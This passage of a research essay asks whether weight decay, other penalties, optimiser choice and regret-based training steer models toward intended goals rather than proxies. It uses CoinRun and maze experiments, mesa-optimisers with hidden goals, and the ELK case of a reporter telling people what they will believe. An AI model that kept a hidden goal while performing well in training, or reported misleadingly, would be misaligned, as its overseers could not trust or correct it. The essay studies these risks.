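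By the same reasoning, weight decay could also work against the intended goal. If a model already has that goal, but a simpler proxy would lead to the same behaviour in training, decay should push the model towards the proxy.

Both sides assume that the model moves towards whichever goal needs the smallest weights, but they disagree about which goal that is. Suppose storing a hidden goal adds 3 units to the weight penalty and storing the aim of doing well in training adds 5. A network that stores both has a penalty of 8, and dropping the hidden goal lowers it to 5. But a model that can plan may not need to store the second aim, because it can work out each time that doing well in training serves its hidden goal. Its penalty is then only 3, and switching to the other aim would raise it to 5. If the network already represents, for some other purpose, what its trainers reward, the aim might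 need only a pointer to that representation. The pointer might add perhaps 1 unit, so switching would lower the penalty from 3 to 1. Nobody has measured these penalties in a real model. Pretrained models represent so many concepts that most goals might add little to the penalty, in which case weight decay would barely favour one over another.

Even if everyone agreed on which goal was simplest, the model might not reach it. Boursier and colleagues' theorem describes a drift along connected solutions that all fit the data, and the drift can stop before it finds the smallest weights overall. To drift between a paperclip goal and a staple goal, a model would have to keep behaving well in training at every step. The drift may also be too slow. Weight decay was negligible in Kaczér and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, so it would hardly change a goal that a model acquired at that stage.

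*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence on how long unused goals last. Brown and Young rewarded agents for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of those agents to reach a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs.

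The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more popular choice in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had left out when fitting the scores. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

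So further training on something else doesn't necessarily erase an old goal. Brown and Young varied the goals, their order and the distracting objects, but not the strength of weight decay, so their results don't show how much faster a goal would fade with stronger weight decay. They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals.

### Penalising length or computing time

Weight decay is only a rough measure of simplicity. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers two more precise penalties, one on the length of a learned algorithm's description and one on the time it takes to run. The paper is mainly about mesa-optimisers, which are learned algorithms that search for actions that do well on some internal objective. That objective may differ from the training objective.

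Penalising the length of the learned algorithm should make search algorithms more likely. A general procedure for searching mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through a long maze, so a strong enough penalty could produce a search algorithm even if training used only one maze. Penalising computation time should have the opposite effect, because looking up a stored rule of thumb is faster than searching.

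If a model does search, though, a time penalty tends to favour a proxy objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them caring about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes less reasoning. They call the time penalty a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

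A length penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because there are usually many more proxies than intended goals. If the intended goal and 99 proxies fitted the training data equally well, and their lengths were drawn at random from the same range, the intended goal would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the shortest. The lengths of real goals aren't random, and a designer might know that the intended goal is unusually simple. When the designer has no such knowledge, Hubinger and colleagues expect several proxies to be simpler than the intended goal in most cases.

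They offer these as hypotheses that they had not tested experimentally. They also describe weight regularisation as a very coarse way to select for what happens inside a model. They would prefer training to select models by examining their internal workings in more detail, but considered this out of reach in 2019.

### Penalties meant to favour honest answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explored in more detail how to design a penalty. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

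The developers want a reporter that translates the information inside the predictor into answers. But they can train it only on questions that people can answer correctly, and a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe does just as well on those. The two reporters give different answers when a thief tampers with a camera in a way no person could detect. No training example covers this case, since the people labelling the examples would get it wrong. The labels therefore can't favour the translator, so something else must, which makes this a good setting for the proposal.

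The first penalty they consider is on complexity, for which they mention weight decay and early stopping. The imitator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only to know where the predictor keeps each fact. Their counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very unlike human ones. Suppose the imitator costs 100, and the translator costs 30 for every layer of abstraction between the predictor's physics and everyday objects. The translator costs 90 with three layers and 120 with four. As predictors become more capable, the translator may become more expensive while the imitator costs the same. (The imitator might become more expensive too, if people learn more about the world with the help of other AI systems.)

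Penalising computing time looks more promising. The imitator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the training questions need only easy reasoning, because the imitator's work is then small and fixed, and a large enough predictor could again make translating slower. Christiano, Cotra and Xu could not rule out that some set of training questions is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, and they left this open.

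*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for relying on things the predictor works out late. The forecast video comes last, so an imitator that needs it would be penalised more than a translator that needs only the diamond's position. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for using late information therefore does better by reporting what people will believe.

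Two further penalties have similar weaknesses:

- An imitator needs only the video, so it would work with many different predictors, and developers could penalise that. But an imitator could check for the one predictor it expects and give nonsense answers with any other.
- Developers could compare answers across similar situations and penalise inconsistencies. An imitator might then learn to give answers that look consistent to people, although Christiano, Cotra and Xu think some consistency check could still give the translator an advantage.

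The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from an early 2022 contest that resembled dropout. The idea was to give the reporter a random subset of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some subsets would be enough for translating but not for imitating. This can't work if imitating needs less information than translating. For example, if any 10% of the activations are enough to imitate a person but translating takes 40%, every subset that is enough for translating is also enough for imitating.

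Another proposal penalised reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each of ten attempts. People can see it go up on the first nine, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The imitator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays "stolen". But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest translator would then have to change its answers abruptly too.

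These counterexamples are imagined worst cases. They show that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work, as the researchers required, but a penalty could still work on the models that developers actually train. The complexity argument does resemble behaviour in real networks. In Li and colleagues' experiments with parentheses, the same weight decay favoured counting or nesting depending on the number of layers, which has nothing to do with the designer's intention.

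### Goals in games and mazes

Reinforcement learning has produced the clearest examples of agents that learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

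The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one, so training didn't favour going to the coin over going to the wall beside it. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. The coin may not have to appear all over the level during training. The recordings in *coinrun videos* show an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level and then collected it wherever it was. A mouse in a maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be, but it kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

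It is unclear whether weight decay or dropout could have had the same effect, because I found no experiment that varies either one and measures which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues list neither among their agents' hyperparameters.

Researchers have tested dropout and L2 regularisation on agents, but to reduce overfitting rather than to favour the intended solution. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* reports that both noticeably reduced the gap between training and test performance in CoinRun, with 500 training levels. However, the test levels were of the same kind as the training levels, so a high score didn't show whether an agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers dropout, L1, L2 and weight decay as remedies for overfitting. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary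 Objectives* (2025) notes that the role of regularisation is much less clear in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and that an agent's performance can depend heavily on the strength of L2.

The experiment would be simple to run. CoinRun agents would be trained with several values of λ, several dropout rates and the coin placed randomly in 0%, 0.5% or 2% of levels, then tested with the coin moved. The linear model from the section on image and text classifiers suggests that with no randomly placed coins, weight decay would favour whichever goal needs smaller weights, which could well be "go right". With a few, weak decay might help the agent learn the intended goal, and strong decay might make it ignore those coins. These predictions are little more than guesses, because the linear model learns from labelled examples, whereas an agent's behaviour also determines which situations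 it sees next.

### Choosing levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* changes the training levels instead of adding a penalty. In this 2025 paper, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use regret, which is the difference between the best score an agent could get on a level and the score it does get:

regret = best possible score − actual score

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and an agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 in those and 0 in the rest. Its average score is 0.99, so ordinary training does little to change it. But its regret, the gap between the best possible score and its own, is 1 in every maze where the cheese is somewhere else. If a second program chooses the training mazes to make regret as high as possible, it will pick those mazes until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

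Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one result for ordinary training and one for training that minimises worst-case regret, with scores between 0 and 1. Ordinary training that gets within ε of the best average score can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy, if the two goals call for different behaviour in no more than a share ε of the training levels. By contrast, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible will also be within ε of the best score after deployment, however common each level becomes. The second result assumes that the program choosing the levels can find the ones with the highest regret.

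The experiments used three maze games, with separating levels making up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the original training levels. Ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked with 1%, and some worked with less. The most capable method, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score on each, worked well in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

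In real training, the best possible score is rarely known and has to be estimated from what the agent has achieved so far. This caused a failure in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and only the chests earn a reward. Most training levels had many chests and few keys, so collecting keys was a good proxy. In the levels that separated this proxy from the intended goal, chests were rare and the agent seldom got a high score by chance, so the estimates of the best score and the regret were too low. With these estimates, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

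With this approach, the developer doesn't have to guess the proxy beforehand, but does need a way to generate levels where the proxy fails and a reward that is correct on those levels. A game engine provides both. The developer in the vault example has neither, because it is impossible to reward correct answers about a theft that nobody can detect.

### The tuning problem

Even if some value of λ leads to the intended solution, the designer still has to find it. Ordinary held-out data can't identify that value if every solution gets them right. Bombari and Mondelli showed that when a shortcut has exceptions, such data can even favour a λ that increases reliance on the shortcut. The designer therefore needs a test on which the solutions give different answers. But anyone who has labelled examples for such a test could add them to the training data, and in CoinRun a small share of such levels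 was enough for the agent to learn the intended solution.

One reply is that setting a single number takes far fewer examples than training does. Training on 2% of 100,000 levels takes 2,000 examples, and a large network could memorise a set of only 20. But 20 examples are often enough to compare two models. If one model gets 90% of such cases right and the other gets 60%, the better one will score higher on a test of 20 more than 98% of the time.

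Choosing settings by their scores on a small test works less well when the designer compares many settings. If 30 settings all produce models that answer 60% of questions correctly on average, there is about a 10% chance that at least one model will score 18 or more on a 20-question test. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their learning-rate schedules, whose apparent advantages shrank as they added test questions.

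A bigger difficulty is that the random seed also affects which solution a network learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed, then offered each one a yellow gem and a green line. Many chose the line and others chose the gem. Digital images make yellow by mixing red and green, and they think some agents had learned to look for red and others for green. In another experiment, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

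A λ that works in one run may therefore fail in the next. The designer would have to train several networks at each setting, and even ten networks would have only a 2% chance of including an outcome that occurs in 1 of 512 runs. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so testing five values of λ with ten seeds each would take 1,500 GPU-hours. The designer still needs to test the final model directly on fresh examples, because the ones used to choose λ no longer give an unbiased result.

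There may also be no good value to find. On Waterbirds, Truong and Truong got a worst-group accuracy below 10% at every λ they tried. The few examples used to choose a setting can often help more if used differently, for example to retrain a classifier's last layer or as inputs for a KL penalty. Using them to choose a setting is therefore useful mainly when there are too few for anything else and one of the settings reliably produces the intended solution.

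Another option is to look inside the network instead of testing it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, attention patterns on ordinary strings predicted which rule a network followed, though only moderately well for new settings. But to learn what the patterns meant, the researchers had to compare them with the results of separating tests. Looking inside could reduce the number of test examples needed if the link between pattern and rule found on one task also held on another, which those experiments didn't test.

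CoinRun shows how such evidence can mislead. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Judging by the critic alone, someone would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, which showed that the actor had learned a different proxy from the critic.

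If a designer chooses among many models by an internal measure, the choice will also favour models that score well on it without having learned the intended solution. This risk is minor with five values of λ. It is more serious if the measure is part of the loss, because every training step then pushes the network to score well on it. Several proposals that earned only honourable mentions in the 2022 contest on honest reporting had this weakness, because an imitator could pass the check by disguising its reasoning.

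### Choosing optimisers for the solutions they find

Engineers mostly choose an optimiser because it trains quickly. The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should also choose it for the kind of solution it finds. A network's architecture determines which solutions are possible, and the optimiser affects which of those solutions training can reach.

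Pascanu and colleagues first compare Adam-type optimisers with Shampoo. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how the weights affect one another's gradients. They argue that this avoids unnecessary changes to the weights and preserves more of what the network has already learned. They trained small networks on pairs of handwritten digits, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. After the last pair, networks trained with Adam did well only on that pair, but those trained with Shampoo still recognised some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't remove the difference. In a related experiment with three tasks and ten seeds, networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy, and their activations varied in fewer independent directions.

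The other example is an optimiser that multiplies each weight's gradient by the size of the weight raised to some power. With a power of 1, a weight of 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01 that has the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and the network comes to rely on relatively few large ones. Training is slower and needs more careful tuning, but Pascanu and colleagues accept this because engineers can then shrink the network without losing much accuracy.

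The paper considers two objections. The first is that an engineer could often get the same effect by writing the network's weights in a different form, so there may be no need to change the optimiser. The paper accepts this, but points out that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can still change the optimiser even though they can't redesign the model. The second objection is that a network should learn everything from data, without preferences built in by hand. The paper's answer is that every training method already has preferences, so engineers may as well understand them and choose deliberately. It also expresses doubt that more data alone will teach networks exact algorithms or how to combine known parts in new ways.

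This is a good reason to study optimisers, but none of their experiments sets an intended rule against a proxy. Remembering earlier tasks and using few weights could each favour a proxy instead of the intended rule. Brown and Young found that early goals persist, so an optimiser that forgets less might preserve an early goal more strongly, whether or not it was the intended one. In Ortega's experiment, whether AdamW or SGD with L2 did better depended on how many inputs carried the shortcut. An engineer would have had to know what the shortcut was and how it was spread across the inputs to pick the better optimiser.

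### Settings compared with data

Adding examples where the proxy fails changes how well the two solutions fit the training data. A penalty does not change the fit, and it favours the intended solution only if that solution already incurs a smaller penalty. Better data is therefore usually more reliable, and using it requires less knowledge of the network.

The effort needed to get suitable data varies much more. In a game, moving the coin in 2% of levels takes a few lines of code. For photographs, someone has to find or make pictures of water birds on land. For a language model, Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest that someone has to cover each kind of situation separately, since corrections about capital cities did not help with divisors. Changing λ requires no new examples, but checking that the change worked requires both new examples and many more training runs.

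Changing the training data isn't fully reliable either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents still learned the proxy in two games until about one training level in ten distinguished it from the intended goal, and networks can memorise exceptions instead of learning from them. Settings can help when the data isn't enough. On Waterbirds, strong L2 hurt ordinary training but helped when Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to minimise its loss on the worst group, because L2 stopped it from memorising the exceptions and the worst-group loss stopped it from ignoring them.

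In the vault example, nobody can label a case that separates the intended solution from the unintended one, so a penalty may be the only option. Without such labels, nobody could test whether the penalty had worked either, and the designer would have to rely on an argument that honest answers incur a smaller penalty.
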